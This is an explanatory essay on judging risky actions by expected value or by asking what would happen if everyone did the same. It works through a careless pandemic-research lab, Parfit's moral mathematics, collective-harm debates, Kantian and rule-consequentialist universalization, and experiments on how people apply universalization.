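# Judging a risky action by its expected value or by what would happen if everyone did the same

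## Two ways to justify a risky action

A risky action is one that may do serious harm or none. Moral philosophy offers two ways of judging it. The *single-act test* judges the action by its expected value, taking other people's likely conduct as given. The *universalization test* judges it by the outcome if everyone in a similar position acted on the same rule. People commonly use the first when they say "it won't make any difference" and the second when they ask "what if everybody did that?". The tests often agree. When they don't, people who rely on different tests can argue for a long time without noticing that they are answering different questions.

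### A careless laboratory

The AI researcher David Krueger gives an example in *marginal risk is bs*, a blog post on AI policy. A laboratory does gain-of-function research, which means altering a pathogen so that it spreads more easily or does more damage, in order to study it. Security is poor, and the laboratory estimates that it has a 1% chance every month of causing a pandemic. Then its staff learn that another laboratory is just as careless. Krueger asks whether that makes it all right to carry on, and answers, "Obviously not."

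The 1% is a round number chosen for the sake of argument. It comes to about 11% a year, whereas a risk assessment cited in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* put the yearly chance of an accidental pandemic from all such research in the United States at between 0.002% and 0.1%. But the example is realistic in assuming that other laboratories do similar work. According to *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, 14 laboratories were working in 2017 on bird flu viruses modified to pass through the air between mammals. The risk from one facility in one year is probably low but much higher when added up over many facilities and years.

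To run the single-act test on Krueger's laboratory one needs an expected value: the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. With only two outcomes the sum is short. Let *p* be the chance that this month's work starts a pandemic, *H* the harm if it does, and *B* the good the work does if nothing escapes. Then:

expected value = (1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *H*

Suppose that a pandemic would kill 2 million people (*H*) and that a month of research that doesn't cause one would save 1,000 lives through better vaccines (*B*, an invented figure). If the chance *p* that the month's research causes a pandemic is 1%, the expected benefit is 990 lives saved and the expected harm is 20,000 deaths. Compared with doing nothing, the research has a net expected loss of 19,010 lives, so it fails the expected-value test by a wide margin. With the same *B* and *H*, it would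 pass if *p* were below about one in 2,000.

Researchers have calculated the expected deaths from a virus escaping a laboratory. Klotz (2019) estimated 8,700 likelihood-weighted deaths for one laboratory in one year if the virus were as lethal as the 1918 influenza, and 109 if it were more like seasonal flu. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, reproduces an estimate by Lipsitch and Inglesby of a 0.01% to 0.1% chance per laboratory-year of a pandemic that kills between 2 million and 1.4 billion people, from which they calculated 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths. (The two low ends actually multiply to 200.) Fouchier, who did experiments of this kind himself, estimated that a laboratory with his precautions would cause one pandemic in 33 billion years, which would make the expected harm almost zero.

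According to Klotz, defenders of the research believe either that the chance of a release is infinitesimal or that the benefits in preventing a pandemic are large enough to justify the risk. In the formula, they argue that *p* is small or that *B* is large. Both arguments concern a single act, without reference to other laboratories.

### Where the other laboratories come in

Other laboratories affect the single-act test by changing the *baseline*, which is what would happen if the agent did not act. So far the baseline has been a world without any risk of this kind. If a second laboratory is already running the same 1% chance, the baseline includes that 1%, and the test measures how much risk the first laboratory adds. This added risk is the *marginal risk*, the notion that Krueger's post criticizes.

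If the two laboratories' accidents are independent, the first laboratory's carelessness adds nearly as much risk as before. Together they have a 1.99% chance of causing at least one pandemic in a month, so the first laboratory contributes 0.99 percentage points instead of 1. With 13 careless neighbours, it would still contribute about 0.88. So Krueger's "Obviously not" also holds up on the single-act test, at least for this version of the story, because the laboratory's carelessness adds to the risk from its neighbours.

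Suppose the case is the same except that the laboratory's funder would respond to a shutdown by moving the experiments to another laboratory with equally bad security. The baseline then includes both the risk and the 1,000 lives the research might save. Carrying on adds nothing to either, so its expected value is zero and the single-act test no longer counts against it.

That zero is a sum of *impartial value*, which counts everyone affected and gives a death in a distant country the same weight as a death in the building. The laboratory's director may be thinking of *private value*, which counts only what happens to the person or firm that acts. By that measure, carrying on looks attractive, since the laboratory keeps its grants and jobs and the danger to its staff is slight. If a pandemic killed 2 million out of 8 billion people, evenly spread, a month's work would expose each employee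 to about a one in 400,000 chance of dying in it. An impartial sum and a private sum can both be correct and still favor opposite choices, so a claim that some risk is "worth it" means little until one knows whose gains and losses it counts.

The universalization test starts from a *rule*, a statement of what to do, in which circumstances, and for what reason. The director's rule might be to keep working at a 1% monthly risk if another laboratory would otherwise take over the work, because stopping would change nothing. The test also needs a *reference class*, the set of agents who count as in a similar position. In this example, the class is the 14 laboratories, and we imagine that all of them are as careless as Krueger's.

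If all 14 follow the rule, the chance of at least one pandemic is 13% in a month and about 82% in a year. On the invented figures, and counting no more than one pandemic a month, they save about 14,000 lives a month and lose about 262,000. If all 14 stop, the funder has nobody left in the class to turn to, and the risk from this source is gone. So the reason in the director's rule, that "stopping would change nothing", holds for each laboratory individually but not for all 14 together.

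So the same laboratory, with the same accident rate, passes one test and fails the other, even though the arithmetic is correct in both. The results differ because the single-act test is about the difference this laboratory makes, while the universalization test is about what the world is like when laboratories in this position behave this way.

### Both sides can calculate

Both methods calculate expected value, so this is not a contest between numbers and principles. The verdict against the 14 laboratories came from calculating the expected value of the rule instead of the act.

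In moral theory, the single-act test is closest to *act consequentialism*. Consequentialists assess things solely by how good their consequences are. Act consequentialists apply this directly to acts, so they hold that an act is wrong if some available alternative would have produced more good. This is a claim about what makes an act wrong, and hardly any consequentialist thinks people should calculate before every decision. As Brad Hooker explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003), people often lack the information, or would need more effort to get it than the decision is worth, or would make mistakes, especially in their own favour. A more disputed worry is that nobody could trust neighbours who were ready to steal or lie whenever they calculated that it would do the most good. Most act consequentialists therefore recommend living by ordinary rules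 such as "don't harm innocent others", while holding that an act that follows the rules can still be wrong.

*Rule consequentialists* choose rules by their consequences and then judge acts by the rules. Hooker names George Berkeley as arguably the first of them. Berkeley wrote in 1712 that the public good of mankind determines the rules, but "our practice must be always shaped immediately by the rule". In one modern version, an act is wrong if it violates the code of rules that would have the greatest expected value if the overwhelming majority of each new generation accepted it. Hooker suggests 90% as a defensible figure for that majority, but admits that any exact percentage is somewhat arbitrary. A more general name for such a figure is the *compliance rate*, the share of the reference class assumed to follow the rule. The expected value is calculated by the same multiplication and addition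 as before. Hooker adds that the available evidence must justify the probabilities, which excludes "crazy estimates" that somebody happens to hold. This condition applies equally to single acts. Critics object, among other things, that rule consequentialism amounts to worshipping rules, but their objections concern whether to choose rules this way, not how to calculate expected value.

Under Kant's first formula of the categorical imperative, people should act only on maxims (Kant's word for rules in the sense used here) that they could at the same time will as a universal law. The test is whether a person can coherently will that everyone act on the maxim, not whether the action has a high expected value. A laboratory that risks pandemics in order to learn how to prevent them might well fail this test, because it would defeat the purpose of the work if every such laboratory did the same.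 On the standard reading, the formula tests whether a maxim is morally permissible, but W. Clark Wolf argues in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law as a Test of Causality* that it tests whether a maxim is the cause of an action at all.

Kant and the rule consequentialists disagree about what makes a rule acceptable, but both imagine everyone following the rule before they judge it. C. D. Broad noticed this similarity in 1916. Later writers called his remark a plain mistake because the two theories use different standards to judge the imagined world. Scott Forschler (2017) defends Broad in *Universal practice and universal applicability tests in moral philosophy*, arguing that the universalizing step is identical in both theories and open to the same criticisms. That step seems the right way to distinguish the universalizing test from the expected-value test. A person can apply the universalizing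 test with or without calculating consequences.

### Two things people mean by "universalizable"

The word "universalizable" covers two quite different demands, and Forschler complains that many philosophers systematically confuse them.

One principle is that a moral judgment must apply to all similar cases, which Forschler calls *universal applicability*. If this laboratory may carry on, so may any laboratory in exactly the same circumstances, whoever runs it. This rules out special pleading, but a defender of the single-act test can accept it without changing their view. The circumstances include what others are doing, so a director whose work would move elsewhere if the laboratory stopped can consistently say that any other director in that situation may also carry on.

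The other demand, which Forschler calls *universal practice*, is that a practice must be tolerable if everyone adopts it. The director has to consider everyone acting this way together, including the 13% a month, and not only whether to allow others the same conduct one at a time. The universalization test checks only this demand.

The two demands are easy to confuse, and Kant may have confused them. In *From Supervenience to "Universal Law"*, Forschler argues that Kant begins with the requirement that whatever justifies an action for one agent must justify it for any agent in the same conditions, but replaces it with a different kind of universalization when he states the formula of universal law. If that is right, an argument for treating like cases alike doesn't by itself support asking what would happen if everybody did the same.

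Asking what would happen if everyone did the same also has a weakness, which is one reason Forschler thinks universal applicability is a decisively better basis for moral rules. "Always drive on the left" is a good rule where everyone follows it, but following it in a country where others drive on the right kills people. A test based only on full compliance can justify conduct that is disastrous in the actual world, just as the single-act test can justify conduct that is disastrous when enough people copy it.

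The phrase "suppose everyone did the same" can be meant causally or hypothetically, a distinction J. J. C. Smart (1956) took from A. K. Stout in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*. In the causal form, the speaker predicts that if this laboratory carries on, others will probably follow its example, so the harm they do should be included in the expected value of its action. An act consequentialist has good reason to count that harm, unless the act is secret or otherwise has no influence on others. The hypothetical form doesn't depend on this prediction. Smart's example is a person who thinks it wrong not to vote because of what would happen if everyone stayed at home, and who still thinks so after seeing proof that one abstention has no effect on anybody else's. The universalization test uses the hypothetical form, while the causal form is a correction, possibly a large one, to the single-act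 test.

This suggests an order for applying both tests to a real decision. The first step is to calculate the expected value of the single act against a stated baseline. The second is to state the rule behind the act, decide whom it covers, and work out what happens if they all follow it. If the two results differ, they need correcting before one chooses between them, because other people's choices may be linked to one's own and the estimate of *p* may be wrong, as the gap between Fouchier's figure and everyone else's suggests. The next step is to ask whether the people who would bear the risk could accept the rule, since the calculation has counted their lives but nobody has consulted them. The last step is to apply the tests to hard cases, such as companies that compete to build advanced AI and argue, like the director with the mobile funder, that the work would go ahead without them.

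## Calculating the expected value of a single action

The single-act test takes five steps: list the options, fix the baseline, assign probabilities, value the outcomes, and decide whose gains and losses count. The multiplication and addition that follow are easy. Most mistakes happen earlier, when someone leaves out an option or compares the act with the wrong alternative.

### The five steps

In *What We Together Do*, Derek Parfit (1988) imagines ten miners trapped together by rising water. They are equally likely to be in Shaft A or Shaft B, and there is time to close only one floodgate. Gate 1 saves all ten if they are in Shaft A and none if they are in Shaft B. Gate 2 does the reverse. Gate 3 saves nine wherever they are. The expected numbers saved are five, five and nine, so the rescuer should close Gate 3, even though either Gate 1 or Gate 2 would have saved one more. A rescuer who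 considered only Gates 1 and 2 would have found a tie at five and missed the best option. Krueger's careless laboratory could make the same mistake if it considered only carrying on or closing down, when it could also stop for a month to fix its security.

A wrong baseline can be just as misleading. In another mining case, from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), four people standing on a platform can raise a lift and save a hundred miners. Five people are available, and one of them could instead go elsewhere and save ten other lives alone. If all five join the rescue and share the credit equally, each is credited with saving 20 people, which sounds better than ten. But the other four would have saved the miners anyway, so the fifth person adds nothing by joining, and ten people die needlessly. If only four people are available, sharing the credit misleads in the other direction. Each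 one's share is 25 lives, so a rescuer who could save 50 people elsewhere would seem to do better by leaving, but then all hundred miners die. The calculation should compare what happens with the act to the baseline, which is what would happen without it. Someone who says "another person would do it anyway" is making a claim about this baseline, and the claim may be false.

The probabilities must be based on the available evidence, as Hooker requires. The outcomes need a common unit so that losses can be subtracted from gains. In Parfit's example, an act with a one in two chance of saving 20 lives and a one in five chance of losing five has an expected value of 20/2 − 5/5 = 9 lives.

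Whether an action is worth taking can depend entirely on whose gains and losses are counted, as Parfit's treatment of voting shows. He cites an estimate that one vote in a large, closely contested American state has about a one in 100 million chance of deciding a presidential election. The country had 200 million people at the time. Suppose that the better candidate's victory would be worth $100 to the average American and that voting costs the voter $20 in time and trouble. The expected benefit to everyone is $100 × 200 million ÷ 100 million, or $200, so voting is well worth it. The voter's own expected benefit is a ten-thousandth of a cent, far less than the $20 cost.

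### When the disaster is very unlikely

Suppose that an act is certain to bring a benefit of 10 and has a probability *p* of also causing a loss of 1,000,000, in the same units. Then:

expected value = 10 − *p* × 1,000,000

If *p* is 1 in 200,000, the expected loss is 5 and the act passes. If *p* is 1 in 50,000, the expected loss is 20 and the act fails. These probabilities are 0.0005% and 0.002%, and most people would call either of them "practically never".

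Experience doesn't help much in distinguishing a risk of 1 in 200,000 from a risk of 1 in 50,000. Suppose that people have done the act 50,000 times without an accident. The chance of such a record is about 78% if the true risk is 1 in 200,000 and about 37% if it is 1 in 50,000, so the record favours the lower figure by only about two to one. The size of the loss matters just as much. Even at 1 in 200,000, the act fails the expected-value test if the disaster is three times as bad as assumed. These two risks differ only by a factor of four, whereas published estimates for laboratory escapes differ by many orders of magnitude.

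It therefore helps to calculate the break-even probability, here 1 in 100,000, and check whether the evidence shows that the risk is clearly above or below it. This is easier than estimating the risk itself. If the evidence doesn't settle this, the calculation hasn't justified the act, however precise the figures look.

Parfit thinks that treating a chance this small as zero is usually harmless when only a few people could be affected, but not when the stakes are very high or when people run the same risk many times. He asks whether a nuclear engineer could reasonably ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people, which is an expected loss of one life. If a country's reactors contained 1,000 components, each with a one-in-a-million chance per day of failing catastrophically, the chance of at least one catastrophe within 1,000 days would be about 63%.

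### Acts that seem to make no difference

Parfit discusses these cases in a chapter called "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics". Two of the mistakes are sharing out the credit for a rescue and ignoring small chances. The other three are ignoring the combined effects of a set of acts, ignoring very small effects on very many people, and ignoring effects that nobody can perceive.

His best-known example is the *harmless torturers*. At first, each of a thousand torturers had one victim and turned a switch on that victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn made a noticeable difference, but together the turns caused severe pain. Now each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer just as much, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

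A torturer used to turn a switch a thousand times on one person and now turns it once on each of a thousand people. If each turn adds one unit of pain, the total is the same, so the new arrangement is just as bad. This assumes that pain can increase by an amount too small to notice. Parfit believed that it can, but because many people disagree, he thought it safer in 1984 to say that each torturer acts wrongly as a member of a group whose members together cause great suffering.

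In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Shelly Kagan (2011) tries to assess individual acts without appealing to the group's combined effect. He argues that when many acts together cause harm, some of them do make a difference, and that people who don't know which ones should count the chance that theirs is among them. Suppose that every thousandth act of some type triggers a harm of 1,000. Each act then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing that harm, so its expected harm is 1. If the act's benefit is less than that, it fails the single-act test. The distance between triggers doesn't matter as long as the harm grows in proportion, because a 1 in *T* chance of a harm of *T* is always an expected harm of 1.

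Kagan's own example is a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. A customer makes a difference only if the day's total is an exact multiple of 25, and then every customer does, not just the 25th. If 25 people buy a chicken, any one of them could have prevented the order by staying away. If 67 people buy one, none of them could have, since the butcher would also order two crates after 66 sales. A customer who knows nothing about the total should put the chance of an exact multiple at 1 in 25, so the expected harm is again one chicken's suffering.

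Kagan accepts that if a customer has reliable information that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken, her purchase has no expected harm, and that a consequentialist then has no objection to it unless it influences other people.

### Buffers

Real customers don't get such exact information, but Mark Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences*, argues that they often know enough to reach the same result. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. Dividing the effect evenly would give each purchase a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing 5,000 more shirts, which is an expected effect of one shirt. But a customer who knows the sales history can see that there is almost no chance that their purchase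 will be the one that takes sales past 18,000, so its expected effect is close to zero.

Budolfson thinks meat works in much the same way. Shops and wholesalers always have some meat that they throw away or sell for other uses, and this slack absorbs small changes in demand before they reach the farm. It needn't be large as long as it is reliable. He adds that American ranchers decide how many cattle to raise based mainly on their land, their budgets and the price of feed. Even a purchase that somehow raised the price of cattle by a cent would affect the number raised much less than we would expect from the average.

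A formula shows what the disagreement is about. Let *H*(*k*) be the total harm if *k* people act, and let *P*(*k*) be the probability that exactly *k* others act. Then:

expected harm of one act = the sum, over every *k*, of *P*(*k*) × [*H*(*k* + 1) − *H*(*k*)]

The bracketed term is the harm that one more act adds when *k* others act. In the example with a trigger at every thousandth act, this harm is 1,000 at each trigger and zero everywhere else. Kagan gets an expected harm of 1 because he assumes that the agent is as likely to be at a trigger as at any other point. If a buffer reduces that chance from one in a thousand to one in a million, the expected harm falls to 0.001, and a very small benefit is enough to justify the act.

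But a buffer doesn't make the expected harm of every act small. Budolfson quotes Allan Gibbard's observation that the combined effect of several acts is the sum of what each would add, taken one after another. So if a buffer makes most of those additions zero, the rest must account for all of the harm. If a customer expects Richard's other sales this month to total between 17,900 and 18,099, with each total equally likely, her purchase has a 1 in 200 chance of causing 5,000 more shirts, or 25 expected shirts. Information about where an act falls in the sequence can therefore make its expected harm much higher than average, as well as much lower.

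Alastair Norcross has replied that these criticisms don't defeat his and Kagan's calculations, and that even significantly different figures could support the same conclusion. He had earlier supposed that the chicken industry raises 250,000 fewer birds a year for every 10,000 people who give up chicken. One person's decision would then spare 25 birds a year in expectation. If buffers reduced that number by 90%, the decision would still spare 2.5 birds a year in expectation, which may well outweigh the pleasure of eating chicken. But Budolfson thinks the chance of making a difference can become almost infinitesimal, and a reduction that large would change the verdict. Philosophers can't settle how large the reduction is without studying how the industry works.

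Richard Yetter Chappell replies differently in the blog post *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020). He argues that if everyone else is certain to cause the harm whatever one person does, that person's sacrifice would be futile, and a theory is right to permit them not to make it. The troubling cases for consequentialism are those in which everyone follows it correctly and together they still cause the harm.

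Climate change raises a further difficulty, because other people's emissions never stop. Suppose one car journey pushes the atmosphere over some harmful threshold. Julia Nefsky's *Climate Change and Individual Obligations* reports Budolfson's argument that everyone else's emissions would have pushed it over a fraction of a second later anyway. John Broome answers that the weather is chaotic, so even a tiny difference in timing could change where a storm strikes. Nefsky replies that such a change is as likely to be for the better as for the worse, so the two possibilities cancel out. She grants that a journey could do lasting harm if global emissions happened to peak exactly at a threshold, but thinks this highly unlikely.

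Even if the expected harm is large enough to matter, Nefsky doubts that judging actions by it gives the right answers. She compares Ms. Lavish, who drives her SUV for fun most Sundays and often flies on holiday, with Ms. Green, who lives frugally and occasionally drives to the woods to hike. If one of Lavish's drives produces the same emissions and enjoyment as one of Green's, the two have the same expected value, so either both are wrong or neither is. An act consequentialist could accept this, since Lavish still does more harm overall by taking many more trips, but her Sunday drive would then be no worse than Green's, however she lives the rest of the week.

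### Harms without a sharp threshold

The threshold argument needs at least one point at which one more act makes things worse. Kagan argues there must be one even in the torture case. If the victim were asked "are you in pain?" at every setting of the machine, the answer would be "no" when the machine is off and "yes" at full power. If every setting felt exactly like the one before, the answer would stay "no" all the way up. So at least one step must feel different, perhaps so slightly that the victim would report mild discomfort 11 times in 100 instead of 10.

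Nefsky disagrees, writing in *Featured Philosop-her* (2016) that an act sometimes "simply has no chance of making a difference". In her version of the torture case, each torturer turns a dial up by one notch, and no notch changes how the victim feels, although a thousand notches take him from no pain to agony. More current causes more pain in the long run, but she denies that every small increase, or any particular one, must add to the pain. If she is right, the chance of triggering a harm is exactly zero, so the expected harm is also zero, however large the possible harm. Kagan considers the objection that if the victim answers differently at two settings, this shows some difference between them but not a difference in pain. He replies that the victim is reporting how each setting feels, so a different report is a sign of a different feeling.

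Parfit gives another reason to doubt that a harm can grow without increasing at any step. In his example, a thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart, and a thousand desperately thirsty men share it equally. Once each man has a tenth of a pint, one more contribution gives him another thousandth of a pint, which is too little to notice. If relief nobody can notice isn't relief, then each man's thirst is at least as bad after every contribution as it was before. If we can chain these comparisons, his thirst is at least as bad after a whole pint as after a tenth. Since that is absurd, Parfit concludes that thirst can ease by amounts too small to notice. On his view, each contributor gives each of the thousand men a thousandth of a pint's relief, and these small benefits add up.

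In *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), Chappell similarly argues that in collective harms in general, either many acts each make a small difference or a few acts each make a large one. The expected value of a single act is much the same in both cases.

This reply works if we can put a number on the harm at every step, because zeros can't add up to a large total. Nefsky could hold that no step makes the pain worse only by denying that pain can be measured in this way. That may be the more serious challenge to the single-act test, because the test gives no result without a number for the harm to multiply by the probability.

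### How far the test goes without a rule

People who defend a harmful practice by saying that their own part makes no difference are making a factual claim, and the single-act test can often show that it is false. They need some reason to think that they are far from a threshold or that the same harm would happen anyway. A small share of the practice, or a low chance of triggering the harm, is not enough. A factory owner who knows only that pollution becomes deadly at some level has no such reason, so we can object to the factory's pollution without asking what would happen if every factory did the same.

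Sometimes a single action makes no difference to the outcome. Parfit imagines two people who shoot a third at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shot makes a difference, given the other. In 1984 Parfit said that each acts wrongly because they kill the man together. In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, Nefsky asks why someone whose act adds nothing to a harm should count as part of the group that causes it.

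By 1988 Parfit had given up this explanation, writing, "I now believe that the mistake was mine." If neither shooter knows about the other, each has good reason to expect that his shot will kill, so each acts wrongly by the ordinary expected-value calculation. If they planned it together, each acted wrongly earlier, when his agreement made the other more likely to shoot. And when trying for a better outcome requires no sacrifice, people have a reason to try if there is even the slightest chance that enough others will do the same.

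The single-act test gives no grounds for objecting to an action when there was no agreement, each person is certain what the others will do, and stopping has a downside. Each person can then correctly calculate that stopping alone would achieve nothing, even if they would all be better off had they all stopped. To object to any one person's action because of its consequences, one has to consider what they do together, which requires saying what rule they are following and who belongs to the group.

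## Stating the rule and deciding whom it covers

One act can fit many rules, and the universalization test can give a different result for each. *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of John, who uses a new fishing hook on July 17. His rule might be that everybody may use the hook, that everybody named John may use it, or that everybody may use it on July 17. If everybody used it all summer, the lake might run out of fish, but a rule only for people named John would do no damage. Anyone could therefore pass the test by adding enough irrelevant detail to their rule. So before calculating anything, one has to settle what the rule permits and for what reasons, whom it covers, and how many of those people will follow it.

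### The reasons in the rule

One way to keep out irrelevant detail is to build the rule from the agent's own reasons. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) takes this approach. (Hooker here is John Hooker, not the rule consequentialist Brad Hooker.) In its example, someone steals a watch from a shop because he would like a new one and can get away with it. His rule should contain the most general conditions that he regards as justifying the theft. His reasons don't depend on the item being a watch, so the rule covers any item on display in a shop. If everyone stole whenever these reasons applied, shops would install security measures and he could no longer get away with it. He can't rationally believe both that everyone follows his rule and that his reasons still hold, so the theft fails the test.

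One can test whether a detail belongs in an agent's rule by changing it and asking whether the agent would still act. John would still use the hook if his name were Peter or if it were July 18, so his name and the date don't belong in his rule. But the test depends on the agent's honesty. A laboratory director who claims to work to prevent pandemics, but would continue for the grant money alone, has misstated his rule.

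A rule can also be too broad. Kim and colleagues imagine an ambulance driver who turns on the siren whenever it would shorten the journey. If all ambulances did this, other drivers might start to ignore sirens, which would then no longer save any time. This objection doesn't apply to the narrower rule of using the siren in emergencies. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) point out in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* that a customer in a deli can usually go straight to the front for a glass of tap water but probably not for a soda, even if both cause the same delay. The rule "go to the front if you'll be quick" doesn't distinguish between the two requests. A plausible explanation for the difference is that few people come to a deli just for tap water, while nearly everyone in the queue wants to buy something.

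### Kant's two contradictions

The watch thief's failure is a version of what Kant scholars call a *contradiction in conception*. Kant's own example, in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it when he knows he can't. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises and he wouldn't get his loan. Some philosophers think the contradiction is logical, because promising could not exist in such a world. Christine Korsgaard (1985) thinks it is practical, because the false promise would no longer achieve its purpose.

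Kant also describes a *contradiction in the will*. His example is a man who is doing well and decides never to help anyone in trouble. Kant accepts that humanity could survive if everyone did this, so such a world is possible. But the man can't consistently will it, because he will sometimes need other people's help to achieve his own aims. Kant connects contradictions in conception with strict duties, such as not making false promises, and contradictions in the will with duties that leave some latitude, such as in how much to help others.

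The result for Krueger's careless laboratory depends on the director's reason. If he aims to prevent pandemics, universal carelessness would defeat that aim, which looks like a contradiction in conception. If he runs the risk for his salary, careless laboratories might go on paying salaries for years, so the objection must be that he can't will a world with an 82% yearly chance of a pandemic. A director who cared little about his own safety might reply that he can. Kant's defenders would say that no rational agent can be indifferent to a catastrophe that threatens everything they want to do, but that claim needs more argument than the case of the false promise does.

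Kant's test also seems to condemn some harmless behaviour. In an example from Barbara Herman, someone plays tennis on Sunday mornings because the neighbours are in church and the courts are empty. If everyone did this, the courts would be full, so the plan would defeat itself just as the false promise does. Yet nobody thinks it is wrong. One could restate the rule as "play when the courts are free", which everyone can follow. But then we need to explain why the tennis player may restate the rule and the man who makes the false promise may not.

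### Marcus Singer's generalization argument

Marcus Singer's *Generalization in Ethics* (1961) is the most thorough attempt to turn "what if everybody did that?" into an argument. Singer argues that if the consequences of everyone's doing *x* would be undesirable, then nobody ought to do *x*. First, if it would be undesirable for everyone to do *x*, then not everyone has a right to do it. Second, we must judge like cases alike, so nobody has a right to do it without a special reason.

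Singer denied that people could escape the argument by replying that not everyone will do *x*. Everyone could give that reply, so it doesn't set any one person apart. If the argument works, it is therefore an answer to people who say their own contribution makes no difference.

But the step from "not everyone" to "nobody" can't always be valid. If everyone farmed, there would be no doctors, builders or clothes, yet it doesn't follow that farming is wrong. Singer noticed that this argument can be reversed, because if nobody farmed we would all starve. He called such an argument *invertible* and held that it proves nothing either way. Whether the argument against the careless laboratories is invertible therefore depends on how we describe what they do. It might be bad if nobody studied dangerous pathogens, so an argument against all such research may be invertible. An argument against doing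 it at a 1% monthly risk isn't invertible, as long as safer laboratories could do the same work.

Singer's other main restriction excludes arguments he called *reiterable*, which work equally well for any arbitrarily chosen time, place or person. For example, someone might argue that nobody may eat dinner at six o'clock, because if everyone did, nobody would be looking after hospitals or power stations. The same argument would rule out seven o'clock, one minute past seven and every other time, leaving no time when anyone may eat.

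Levine and colleagues suggest handling farming more simply, by universalizing the permission instead of the act and asking "what if everyone felt free to do that?" Their own example is dentistry. Society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but everyone already feels free to become one and most people don't want to. The same is true of farming, so the rule needs no special exception for it.

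The result depends on how many people want to do what the rule permits. The reference class might contain everyone who lives by a lake, but only those who want to use a new fishing hook would act. The same permission may be harmless in a village with three keen fishermen and disastrous in a village with twenty. Because the harm depends on how many people act, enlarging the class can make a permission fail the test when it would have passed with a smaller class.

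### How people decide who counts

Levine and colleagues tested whether people actually reason like this. They wrote *U*(*n*) for total welfare when *n* people act. Suppose that *a* people are already acting and that *i* people would act if they felt free to. The two tests then make different comparisons:

single-act test: *U*(*a* + 1) compared with *U*(*a*)

universalization test: *U*(*i*) compared with *U*(0)

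In their main experiment, twenty people on holiday fish in the same lake. A new hook would let each of them catch many more fish. If fewer than three people use it, nothing bad happens, but if more than seven do, the fish will be gone by the end of the summer. John would like to use it and asks each of the others about their plans. In one version, none of them is interested. In the other, they would all like to use it but have decided not to because they worry about the fish. In both versions, John knows that he would be the only one using the hook, so it would do no harm.

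John's action was acceptable to 76% of participants when nobody else was interested in using the hook, but to only 44% when everyone was, although the single-act test should give the same answer in both versions. The analysis included only the 608 of 1,000 participants who accepted the premises, such as that nobody else would use the hook.

Participants might instead have inferred from the others' restraint that the community disapproved of the hook. To check this, the researchers varied whether widespread use of the hook would harm the fish population. In both versions, all the others wanted the hook but stuck to traditional methods out of personal commitment. When more than five hooks would have destroyed the population, 51% of participants judged John's action acceptable, compared with 93% when no number of hooks would have harmed it. The community's disapproval can't explain that difference,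 since the others behaved identically in both versions.

Another experiment bears on Kant's test of whether a plan would defeat itself if everyone adopted it. John now runs a tour boat and wants to use a new motor oil that would kill the fish if too many people used it. His profits don't depend on the fish, so universal use wouldn't defeat his purpose. Still, only 42% of participants found his action acceptable when the fishermen were interested in the oil, compared with 71% when they weren't. Participants seem to have considered what would happen to everyone on the lake, not only whether John's plan would defeat itself.

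Not everyone reasons this way. When the researchers asked the same people about several numbers of interested fishermen, 55% approved of John's action every time and 18% disapproved every time. The remaining 27% changed their answers, mostly when the number passed the harmful threshold. Simply fearing that the others would use the hook after all should have made them object most near the threshold, where one more hook could matter, and less beyond it, where the fish were doomed anyway, but the researchers didn't find that pattern.

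The researchers also tested children aged four to eleven with a similar story about taking stones from a path. The children were more likely to approve when only one child wanted a stone. But most of those who heard both versions gave the same answer each time. Of the 37 who didn't, 26 changed in the direction universalization predicts and 11 in the opposite direction.

These participants had been told what would happen at each level of use. In *When it is not out of line to get out of line*, Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) left people to work it out themselves. They made 39 short videos of a game in which eight characters queue for water and one of them leaves the queue to go straight to it. Some maps had plenty of room for everyone to do this, while on others they would all have got stuck in a narrow passage. One group of 49 people judged whether the character's behaviour was acceptable,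 and another 50 estimated how well things would go if everyone felt free to leave the queue.

The second group's estimates correlated at 0.84 with a computer simulation. The simulated results also helped predict the first group's moral judgments, even after the researchers accounted for how the character's action had affected the others. In one video, jumping the queue slightly improved matters overall, but participants still condemned it, apparently because everyone would have been slower if they had all done it. Kwon and colleagues found signs of universalization in 64% of participants, compared with 51% for total welfare.

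These experiments show that many people use something like the universalization test alongside other methods, but not that they are right to use it. The 55% who always approved of John's hook may have the better view. The experiments also suggest a workable definition of the reference class as everyone who would act for the same reasons if they thought the action was permissible, including people who currently hold back.

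### When the rule mentions what others do

John can reply that he uses the hook only because the others don't, so his rule is "use the hook if at most four others are using it". On a lake that can withstand five hooks, everyone could follow that rule and the fish would survive. This kind of rule is called a *conditional rule*, meaning that what it requires depends on what other people do.

John's reply is an instance of David Lyons's objection in *Forms and Limits of Utilitarianism* (1965). To ask what would happen if everyone did the same, we first have to describe the act, including every circumstance that affects its consequences. The description can omit John's name, which has no effect on the fish, but it must include the number of other hooks on the lake, which does. The rule then permits the hook whenever one more would be harmless and forbids it whenever one more would destroy the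 fish population, just as the single-act test does. Lyons concluded that the universalization test, applied to fully described acts, always gives the same verdict as the single-act test.

One reply is that people have to learn moral rules. Hooker and Fletcher (2008), in *Variable versus Fixed-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism*, count against a code the time, effort and psychological strain of teaching it to each new generation. More complex rules are harder to teach, so the best code will be much simpler than a list of every relevant circumstance. Lyons accepted that his argument doesn't apply to theories in which the code is chosen for a whole society to learn. But this reply is weaker when the reference class consists of a few well-informed organizations, because fourteen laboratories could easily learn a complicated rule about when to stop.

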